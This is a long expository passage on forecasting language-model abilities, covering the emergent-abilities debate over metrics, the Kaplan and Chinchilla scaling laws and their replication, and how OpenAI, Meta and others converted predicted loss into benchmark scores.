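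Token edit distance can be small even when an answer is numerically far off. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If each digit is a token, an answer of 2724 is only one edit from correct, yet it is wrong by 7,000.

Risk assessors often care about exact success too. A program that almost breaks into a computer does not get in, and a laboratory protocol with one wrong step may produce nothing. Real tasks also tend to have many steps, as *Emergent abilities and grokking* points out, and one bad step in a long chain of reasoning can ruin the rest. The steep curve in the ten-token example may therefore accurately describe how usefulness changes, even though the underlying skill is improving slowly.

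This does not refute Schaeffer and colleagues, because, as CSET observes, they never disputed the practical importance of all-or-nothing measures and claimed only that smooth ones could be used to predict them. A risk assessor might reasonably define the danger threshold as a level of complete success and use partial credit to track how quickly models approach it. If a model's success at each step of a twenty-step task rises from 70 to 80 per cent, its rate of complete success rises from about 0.1 to 1.2 per cent. Both rates of complete success would look like failure in a small trial, but if the per-step rate then reached 95 per cent, the model would complete the whole task 36 per cent of the time.

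### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the objection much as it stood in 2023, in which accuracy changes abruptly while the underlying loss changes smoothly and predictably. Results since 2023 fit this account less neatly, and even some from 2022 did not fit it.

Wei and colleagues had measured the loss on the correct answers to six BIG-bench tasks. On all six, the loss improved at scales where the ordinary score was still at chance, so the small models were improving in some way that the score didn't show. But on one task, turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss also had a kink near the scale where the score began to rise. They also tried BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which compare a model's text with a reference answer and give partial credit, and scores on three tasks still jumped.

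The partial-credit results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a measure that gives partial credit can still change abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated BLEU and ROUGE and found that both change sharply when the error rate per token changes only slightly. BLEU compares sequences of up to four words, and the whole score can fall to zero if no four-word sequence matches.

Berti and colleagues review much of the better evidence that came later. Du and colleagues tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on MMLU and a Chinese examination, using the Brier score and the probability of the correct option. Performance still jumped once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and measured how well models learned the facts. They found sharp transitions, including in the loss, as they changed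 the model size or the proportion of biographies. Zhao and colleagues found that near the scale at which a jump occurs, some runs can succeed and others fail when only the random seed differs, even on a smooth measure.

LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, but those of Du and colleagues did not. An earlier observation by Wei and colleagues may help explain why. On three multiple-choice tasks, larger models had a lower loss on both the correct and the wrong options, and the two losses separated only around the scale at which accuracy rose. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models producing less extreme probabilities. An option with a probability close to zero adds a very large loss to the average, and larger models have fewer of these, so their average loss can fall on right and wrong options alike without the models getting better at choosing between them. The gap between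 the loss on the correct options and the loss on the wrong ones is therefore more informative for forecasting a multiple-choice score than the loss on the correct options alone.

Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transitions. On every benchmark, the trend in performance with model size was continuous, although it sometimes went down as well as up. But the models came from many developers who used different data and methods. If each family of models jumped at a different size, the average over all of them would still change gradually. The study is a reason not to expect one universal threshold, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a particular company's next model will jump.

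*Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not others. Researchers have also seen continuous measures change sharply within single training runs, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports several such measures changing abruptly together. Schaeffer and colleagues' warning about measures has therefore held up better than the idea that measures explain the whole phenomenon.

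### Smooth in hindsight

Forecasters need to identify a measure that improves smoothly before the jump occurs. CSET notes that researchers devised the alternative measures only after seeing the jumps, when they already had the large models' outputs and knew which tasks to examine. With enough measures to choose from, someone can probably find one that makes almost any past jump look gradual.

Wei agreed that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it predicted exact success, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. In the 2022 paper, the loss on each task had improved early, yet he and his colleagues could not use this to predict when the score would rise. As a proper test, he proposed using the loss and accuracy of several small models to predict the loss of a large one, then converting that prediction into an accuracy before testing the large model. Much of the later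 work on forecasting has tried to do this.

He also pointed out that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, whereas some other behaviours were unpredictable even from a model trained with half the computation. Any such method has to overcome this difference. On certain tasks, performance got worse over several increases in scale before it suddenly improved, so extending the early part of the curve gets both the direction and the size of the later change wrong.

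An arithmetic answer clearly consists of digits, but it is much less clear how to divide a job like designing an experiment into steps, particularly when no model has yet done it. *Emergent abilities and grokking* gives this as the main reason that predictable loss may not lead to predictable abilities. If a model succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, it will complete 59 per cent of five-step jobs but only 12 per cent of twenty-step ones. To predict how often a model will complete a job, a forecaster therefore needs to know at least how many steps the job has.

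### Learning from examples in the prompt

Sheng Lu and colleagues instead suggested that improvement in a single skill, in-context learning, might have produced what looked like dozens of separate abilities. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt. Larger models are better at it, and most of the 2022 results came from few-shot prompts.

Lu and colleagues tested four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks and separated the effect of examples in the prompt from that of training models to follow instructions. According to Berti and colleagues, models without examples did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks: a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which mostly requires memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that practical emergent abilities depended on in-context learning, and that instruction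 training had not given the models a genuine ability to reason.

If this account is right, forecasters could predict how well the next model will learn from examples (in-context learning) and use that to predict many tasks at once, which would save a good deal of work. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes in-context learning as improving predictably under this account.

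But the jumps still appear when users can put examples in the prompt. If a model can do a task after seeing three examples, someone who wants to misuse it can supply them. The experiments also covered only older models, and Berti and colleagues doubt how far the findings apply to later systems such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which have had much more training in reasoning. The experimental design is still useful because it shows how much of a score comes from the prompt.

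### What "emergence" means in the study of complex systems

The word "emergent" had a history before language models. The physicist Philip Anderson argued in a 1972 essay, "More Is Different", that large collections of particles have properties that nobody can work out by simple extrapolation from a few particles. Wei and colleagues cited the essay as the source of their definition, but Krakauer and colleagues think research on language models has lost the essay's main idea.

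In the study of complex systems, they argue, emergence requires a new, simpler description of the whole that still predicts its behavior well enough. Tracking water molecule by molecule would require the position and momentum of every one, while fluid dynamics uses bulk properties such as total mass and pressure. The change need not be sudden, and suddenness alone is not enough. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone writes its last line, but nobody would call the finished program emergent for that reason.

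They list five conditions for emergence, at least some of which should hold. A new organisation may arise as a system grows, or through a rapid change like a phase transition. The system may form and use compressed internal representations, or develop a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities. What it learns on one task may also carry over to different ones. A benchmark score cannot establish most of these conditions, so researchers have to look inside the model.

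Training makes emergence harder to establish, because an impressive ability might reflect the contents of the training text more than any reorganisation in the network. Krakauer and colleagues use "knowledge-out" emergence for systems such as crystals, where simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. They use "knowledge-in" emergence for systems that absorb structure from a complicated environment, such as brains, economies and language models. They discuss a model that learned from records of moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. They consider this suggestive but unproven, because other researchers found something more like a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the model used the representation to choose moves was weak.

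CSET applies the older meaning of "emergent" to all of a neural network's abilities, because nobody designs them directly, while Krakauer and colleagues would apply it to very few. People who use the word may also mean that an ability arrived suddenly, that nobody predicted it, or that nobody trained the model for it. An ability can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. For example, it can arrive suddenly at a scale that someone predicted, or gradually without anyone having thought to look for it.

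For a forecaster, the stricter definition is mainly a research programme. If someone found a simple description of a model's internal workings that predicted its behaviour, forecasters could use it much as engineers use fluid dynamics to predict how water flows without tracking each molecule. Such a description would be useful even if the ability appeared gradually. Berti and colleagues report evidence of this kind for a handful of abilities, but researchers have not tested most of the 137 on Wei's list against the stricter definition.

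### Choosing and reporting a measure

The forecaster should first write down the outcome that matters to whoever will act on the forecast, which will often be success on the whole task. The forecaster can also use a smoother measure to detect progress. Any published result should include both measures and the rule for converting one into the other.

The second measure should be smooth, which a simulation can test by slightly changing the error rate per token. It should also track the ability in question. On multiple-choice tests this means looking at the wrong options as well as the right one, and on arithmetic it may mean checking the size of the error instead of the number of wrong digits.

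Forecasters have to fix the measure and the conversion rule before anyone tests the larger model. If that model already exists, they can hold back its results and predict them from those of smaller models. Choosing the smoothest of forty measures afterwards can describe a jump, but it does little to show whether the next one is predictable.

Anyone who claims that an ability jumped should report the chance score, the number of test questions, the uncertainty at each data point and the sizes of all the models tested. "No successes in 100 attempts" is more useful than "0 per cent", because readers can work out from it that the true success rate could still be nearly 3 per cent. If two models differ in size by a factor of 25 and none between them was tested, readers can't tell at what size the change happened. Researchers who searched many tasks for jumps should also report how many they searched.

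A reported result should also include the test conditions, such as the number of examples in the prompt, any written-out reasoning and any tools. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends varying the prompts, removing the examples, separating easy questions from hard ones, and looking for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump in performance. If the jump disappears without the examples, the next forecast should be about in-context learning.

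## Predicting the loss of a model not yet trained

Wei's proposed test begins by predicting a large model's loss from the losses of small ones. Developers do this with scaling laws, the closest equivalent in AI to Froude's rule for ships. Froude could rely on the physics of waves, but AI researchers have to train a set of small models and fit a curve to the results. If they train the small models badly, the curve will be wrong even if they fit it carefully.

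### How to make the forecast

The forecaster first trains a "ladder" of models of increasing size, all with the same type of network, mix of text and way of splitting text into tokens. Each model should perform about as well as its size allows, which requires tuning its hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts. These include the learning rate, which controls how far each step shifts the parameters, and the batch size, the amount of text processed before each shift.

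The forecaster then measures every model's loss on the same held-out text and fits a curve to the results from all but the largest models. If the curve predicts the largest models' losses well, the forecaster can refit it to all the results and extend it to the planned model.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to work out how to predict loss in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and were trained on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The researchers varied parameters and tokens separately, because they could not have measured how much each contributes if both had always grown together. To fit their curve, they ran a standard search program from 4,500 starting guesses and kept the best result. They also gave very large errors less weight than usual so that a few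 failed runs would not distort the curve.

### The formula and a worked example

Their formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. It is above zero because most sentences can continue in more than one reasonable way, so even a perfect predictor could not always identify the next token. A/N<sup>α</sup> is the extra loss from limiting the number of parameters, and B/D<sup>β</sup> is the extra loss from training for a limited time on limited text. The exponents determine how quickly these two terms shrink. If α is 0.34, doubling the parameters reduces A/N<sup>α</sup> to 79 per cent of its previous value.

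Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their published constants give it a loss of

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/(1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>)<sup>0.28</sup> = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 usable results from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. Their constants give

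1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>)<sup>0.3658</sup> = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974

The two forecasts differ by less than 2 per cent, but loss falls slowly at this scale. By the replication's constants, lowering it from 1.974 to 1.937 would take about four and a half times as much computation.

The two sets of constants also lead to different decisions about how to divide compute between parameters and text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, because each token requires roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the adjustments. Doubling the parameters therefore takes as much compute as doubling the text. By the published constants, doubling Chinchilla's text would lower its loss by 0.029 and doubling its parameters by only 0.018, so the model should have been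 smaller and trained on more text. By the replication's constants, either doubling would lower the loss by 0.017, so Chinchilla's balance was about right. Besiroglu and colleagues put the best ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter with the published constants and about 20 with theirs. Chinchilla's ratio was 20, which also agreed with two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues had used.

The replication is more believable because its authors found what had gone wrong. The original search program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. The published paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the third term by about 13 per cent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. Restoring the missing decimals changes Chinchilla's predicted loss from 1.937 to 1.921.

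None of this undermined the main advice. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about the same computation as Chinchilla. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large collection called the Pile, and it did better on most other tests too. A change of optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters, probably helped a little. With either set of constants, the predicted loss is higher for Gopher (1.99 or 2.00) than for Chinchilla, so the comparison can't show which set is better.

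The constants also depend on the training text. For Gopher's training budget, the original formula gives a best size of 40 billion parameters. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to models trained on a different collection of web pages and got 70 billion, though some of that gap may come from the faulty search. Even a correct ratio only minimises the loss for a given training budget, and *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that developers often train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run.

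### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The first widely used scaling laws had led to quite different advice. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) concluded that the best number of parameters grows as C<sup>0.73</sup>, where C is the total computation. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5. For a thousand times more computation, the best choice under Kaplan's law is about 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the text, while under Hoffmann's it is about 32 times as much of each. Developers followed Kaplan's law for two years and trained most of the largest models of the time on only about 300 billion tokens.

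Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model. Short runs therefore ended before the rate had come down, which left their loss higher than it needed to be.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan's setup, then changed one thing at a time. The table gives their exponents for one of two datasets.

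| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.835 |
| Also counting the computation in the network's last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.602 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning each model size separately, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.497 |

The learning-rate schedule made little difference, since the last setup reached Hoffmann's exponent without lowering the learning rate. The other changes mattered more, and each affected small models most. Leaving out the last layer understated the computation by about 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest. The warmup, when the learning rate rises from zero at the start of a run, lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which is longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. Kaplan's large batches also gave small models only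 a few hundred parameter updates.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes much of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers. These are a negligible part of a large model but about half of one with 20 million parameters. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate results for models of the sizes Kaplan had trained, left out the embedding parameters, and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding parameters.

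The two explanations give different weight to counting, perhaps partly because they start from different exponents. Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 included a correction for batch size, while Porian and colleagues set out to reproduce the uncorrected exponent, 0.88. In both explanations, Kaplan's small models were a misleading guide to large ones, even though the curve fitted the small models well.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

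OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not part of the training text. OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + c, in which c plays the same role as E, to models trained by the same methods with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. The final loss was almost exactly on the curve. This is impressive given the gap in computation, but OpenAI did not publish the constants, the amount of computation or a margin of error, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

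The other forecast was about HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. OpenAI predicted the pass rate directly from computation, without going through the loss, and used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It fitted the curve

−(average of log pass rate) = αC<sup>−k</sup>

where α and k are positive constants. Averaging logarithms gives hard problems a lot of weight. If a model passes one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time, its ordinary average is 50 per cent, but the average logarithm corresponds to 30 per cent. The method also fails if a small model never solves a problem, because zero has no logarithm.

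OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training ended. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

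The report also gives an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds, when the outcome went against those odds. The task came from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and accuracy had fallen as models grew. GPT-4 reversed this trend, and even a perfect forecast of its loss would not have revealed the reversal.

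### How much tuning small models need

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that poor tuning led many researchers to conclude that scaling laws are unreliable for models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used models with 67 to 134 million for validation, and tested the laws at 268 million.

With 4 randomly chosen combinations of hyperparameters at each scale, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64 combinations a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Most researchers search far fewer combinations than this, but the search is feasible because the models are so small. Training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million, if the training text grows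 in proportion to the parameters.

Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character (another unit for the loss) of the best result, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries at the larger size therefore have about a 73 per cent chance of including a good combination, while the smaller size needs 16 tries for the same chance. A researcher who makes the same small number of tries at every size will tend to overstate the loss most for the smallest models, which makes the curve too steep.

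Lowering the learning rate during each run cut the squared error of the forecast by a further 98 per cent. This is consistent with the results of Porian and colleagues, who also found that lowering the rate reduced the loss, though it hardly affected how to divide computation between parameters and text.

The test at 268 million parameters was a modest extrapolation, to a model eight times the size of the largest fitted one, with about 64 times its computation. Lourie and colleagues warn against going much further, because small errors in the fitted losses cause larger errors in the forecast the further it extrapolates. Suppose three models, each with ten times the computation of the one before, have losses of 3.5, 3.1 and 2.78. A curve with a floor, like OpenAI's, fits these exactly if the floor is 1.5. If slightly poor tuning raises the third loss to 2.80, the best-fitting floor rises to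 1.9. The forecast is then too high by 0.05 for a model with ten times the computation of the third, and by 0.12, six times the original error, for one with a thousand times.

When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but had very different floors. This uncertainty about the floor affected their comparison of two network designs, "pre-norm" and "post-norm", which differ in where the network rescales its internal signals. Pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the curves implied that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm, but when they assumed a shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. They trusted the comparison near the data and favoured pre-norm.

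### Signs of a bad fit

The simplest check is to plot the residuals, the differences between the measured and predicted losses, which should scatter around zero at every scale. Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the residuals from Hoffmann's rounded constants did not. Restoring the missing decimals made the plot look much better, but the fit was still significantly worse than their replication's in a statistical test, so a plot may not reveal every problem.

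A forecaster can also fit different parts of the ladder separately. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted straight lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their most efficient runs and got different predictions from each, a sign that the trend was curved. They left this curvature out of their formula and acknowledged that the best size for a large model might be even smaller than they had estimated.

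Fitted constants can be reported with too much precision. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80 per cent interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on computation. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. The interval was narrow because the search program stopped early each time Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fit, so the constants barely moved from their starting values.

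It is also a bad sign if two analyses of the same models lead to different recommendations. For a model with 67 billion parameters, the recommended number of training tokens was 1.5 trillion under one of Hoffmann's methods and 4.1 trillion under the formula. Agreement is only weak reassurance, since any method can have faults. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in another of Hoffmann's methods, which fits a parabola to the losses of models trained with equal computation.

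The formula does not work for some models. As the amount of training text approaches zero, the predicted loss becomes infinite, but a model that has learned nothing and gives 50,000 tokens equal probability has a loss of 10.8. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five models with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70 per cent higher than others with similar budgets. The formula also implies that adding parameters always lowers the loss, which can be false when a large model is trained on the same small body of text many times.

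The best check is still to leave a model out of the fit, preferably one much larger than the rest, and predict its loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it, but predicts held-back runs less accurately as the gap in computation between them and the fitted runs grows. A successful test at 10 times the computation is therefore limited evidence about a forecast at 1,000 times.

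Even when a curve passes these checks, other curves may fit equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published ladders and looked for other constants that fitted at least as well as those found by the standard procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest run's computation. Depending on the ladder, the most pessimistic curve required 14 to 146 times as much computation as the most optimistic one to reach the same loss. Part of this spread came from poor searching, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75.

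Their remedy is to divide the possible values of the constants into boxes, calculate the smallest error possible within each box, and discard the boxes where that error is too far above the best fit's. The remaining boxes contain every fit close to the best, and the forecaster can report the highest and lowest losses those fits predict. The range doesn't account for mistakes in training the small models, so if they are badly tuned, the large model's loss may still fall outside it.

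## Turning a predicted loss into a predicted ability

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, which few people want to know for its own sake, whereas Froude's rule gave shipbuilders the figure they wanted, the resistance of the full-size ship. To forecast an ability, a developer also has to know what task score goes with the predicted loss, and this conversion has proved much less reliable than the scaling law.

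### Two steps from scale to score

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta predicted its largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Meta first trained small models using between 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and found the best model size for each computation budget. It measured these models' loss on the correct answers to the ARC questions, which is more relevant than their loss on ordinary text. It then fitted a line relating that loss to computation and extended the line to the large model's budget of 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 3,800 times the largest budget used for the small models.

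To convert the loss into a score, Meta fitted an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. For a test with four options per question, a typical version is

score = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e<sup>k(L − m)</sup>)

where L is the loss on the correct answers, m is the loss at which the score is halfway between guessing and perfection, and k sets the steepness. Suppose m is 0.8 and k is 6. A model with a loss of 1.4 would then score 27 per cent, barely better than guessing. At 1.1 it would score 36 per cent, at 0.8 about 63 per cent, and at 0.5 about 89 per cent.

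Small models tend to lie on the flat part of such a curve, where many different values of m and k fit the results about equally well. Meta addressed this by adding its older Llama 2 models to the fit, which had used more computation than the small models and so showed more of the curve. The final forecast was only slightly too low, despite the large gap in computation.

This is still only one benchmark, and the forecast relied on fairly large models from an earlier generation, Llama 2. Those models used different training data and a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so they could easily have followed a different curve from Llama 3's. On this benchmark, the difference evidently did little harm to the forecast.

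The S-shape also means that the same error in the predicted loss can change the predicted score a lot or hardly at all. With the constants above, overestimating the loss by 0.05 lowers the predicted score by half a point if the true loss is 1.4, and by almost 6 points if it is 0.8. Forecasters therefore need the most accurate loss predictions where the ability is improving fastest.

The choice of curve can matter as much as the loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses results from earlier in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to forecast its later scores. On ARC Challenge, forecasts from the loss typically missed by 13 points with an exponential curve and 7 with a sigmoid, while a forecast from another measure of the model's predictions missed by 2. On ARC Easy, which has simpler questions from the same source, the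 exponential curve was almost exactly right, while the sigmoid missed by about 4 points and the alternative measure by 5. Choosing the curve that worked better on one set of questions would therefore have given the worse forecast from the loss on the other.

### Leaving out the loss

Errors in the predicted loss carry over into the predicted score, so a team at Apple tried predicting scores directly from computation. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted the curve

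−ln Q = A/C<sup>α</sup>

where Q is the proportion of correct answers, C is the training computation, and A and α are positive constants that differ between benchmarks. OpenAI's curve for GPT-4's coding score was similar, but Krajewski and colleagues took the logarithm of the average instead of averaging the logarithms, so they did not have to leave out problems that no small model could solve.

They first adjusted multiple-choice scores for guessing, by subtracting the chance score and dividing by one minus the chance score. Suppose one model scores 40 per cent on a four-option test and another with ten times the computation scores 55 per cent. Their adjusted scores are 0.2 and 0.4, whose negative logarithms are 1.609 and 0.916, a fall of 43 per cent. By the formula, another tenfold increase in computation should lower the negative logarithm by another 43 per cent, to 0.52, which gives an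 adjusted score of 0.59 and an ordinary score of about 70 per cent.

Krajewski and colleagues did 130 training runs, using models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. In their main test they used 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. On LBPP, a coding test, the error was only 1.5 points, but the scores were so low that this was 13 per cent of the result.

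They compared this with a more flexible curve that can change slope once. The flexible curve's average error was slightly larger, at 2.5 points, but it was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks. A forecaster would have had no obvious way to know which six before the larger models finished training.

Krajewski and colleagues also extended the formula to runs with different ratios of tokens to parameters, replacing A/C<sup>α</sup> with one term for parameters and another for training tokens. Its predictions for held-out runs were off by 1.8 points on average. Another version predicts how often a model will solve a programming problem at least once in several attempts. They fitted it to results from smaller training budgets and at most 32 attempts per problem, and its predictions for the remaining results were off by 2.8 points on average.

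They report that the one-step method extrapolated better than the two-step method on their data. Their test covers many more benchmarks than Meta's, but a far smaller increase in computation. It also leaves out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those results were too noisy to fit. The method therefore can't be used until some affordable model has begun to do the task. Under the basic formula, scores eventually reach 100 per cent, which is impossible if the answer key contains mistakes. The researchers offer a version with a lower ceiling for such tests.

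### The effect of the wrong options

A multiple-choice score depends on how the correct option's probability compares with those of the wrong options, but the loss on the correct answer depends only on that answer's probability. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct one of four options. Its loss is the same however it divides the other 0.6 among the wrong options, but it answers correctly if each gets 0.2 and incorrectly if one gets all 0.6.

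A larger model can therefore have a lower loss on the correct answer and still get the question wrong. The table shows three invented models answering one question. The rest of each model's probability goes to words outside the options.

| Model | Correct option | Wrong options | Loss on correct option | Brier score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 3.91 | 0.34 | Right |
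| Medium | 0.10 | 0.15, 0.03, 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.71 | Wrong |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.20, 0.06, 0.04 | 1.20 | 0.38 | Right |

The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors over all four options, after their probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, so lower is better. It gets worse before it improves, and only the loss on the correct option falls steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this effect in five families of models and 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training computation across the models in a family. When they scored the models on the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, about 90 per cent of the questions in ARC Challenge had a correlation above 0.75. After they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, the share fell to about 40 per cent. Marking the answers right or wrong weakened the correlations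 further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

Using the Brier score instead of marking answers right or wrong did not restore predictability. Schaeffer's earlier paper, from 2023, had used that score to remove some of LaMDA's jumps in performance, but a measure can be free of jumps and still be hard to predict.

The researchers argue that the fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them can compete with the correct answer. This is a good reason to distrust a conversion that uses the average loss alone, but the average score may still be predictable. Meta predicted one well on the same benchmark. A sigmoid can work if the competition from wrong options changes in much the same way across the small models and the large one. A forecaster couldn't tell from the loss on the correct answers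 whether this had stopped being true.

Forecasters could instead predict the probability a model will give every option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as computation increases, perhaps because larger models are better at recognising what kind of answer a question calls for. But models that gave the correct option the same probability differed by several powers of ten in the probability they gave the wrong ones. The researchers left open whether anyone could fit these trends accurately enough to extend them.

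### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) reports results on 46 tasks for models trained on several collections of text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed those results and found that only 18 of the tasks, or 39 per cent, improved predictably.

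They counted a task as predictable if its scores closely fitted a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, for example

score = a·e<sup>cL</sup> + b

where L is the loss on held-out text and a, b and c are constants. They sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups. On some, larger models did worse, and on others the score changed direction along the way. Some scores improved but with a great deal of noise, and some showed no trend at all. The last group, "breakthrough" tasks, stayed flat and then rose.

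The two titles contradict each other less than they seem to. Gadre and colleagues found clear trends when they averaged over many tasks, and accepted that individual tasks could be hard to predict. If the errors on 17 tasks are independent and of similar size, the error in their average is about a quarter as large as the error on a single task. A predicted average is useful to a company comparing two training recipes, but much less useful to someone who wants to know about one dangerous ability.

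The 39 per cent is easy to misread. Tasks whose scores follow a sigmoid count as irregular because sigmoids are hard to extrapolate, but Meta used one successfully. Small tests also add noise. One BIG-bench task has only 103 questions, so a model guessing among four options could easily score anywhere from 17 to 33 per cent. The 46 tasks are not a random sample of everything people might want to forecast, but even if they were, the true share could be anything from about 25 to 55 per cent.

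Still, Lourie and colleagues found problems that a better choice of curve would not fix. To compare models with different training data, researchers have to measure their losses on the same held-out text, and the choice of text can reverse the result. One comparison was between models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When the loss was measured on C4, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA at a given loss. When it was measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models did better, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

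The trend can also depend on how the experiment is set up. Ten of the tasks appeared in another study, by Magnusson and colleagues, and three of them followed noticeably different trends there. Scores on Commonsense QA rose smoothly in Magnusson's results but changed direction in those of Gadre and colleagues, who gave the models fewer answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's results but not in Magnusson's, because the losses of Magnusson's models were too close together.

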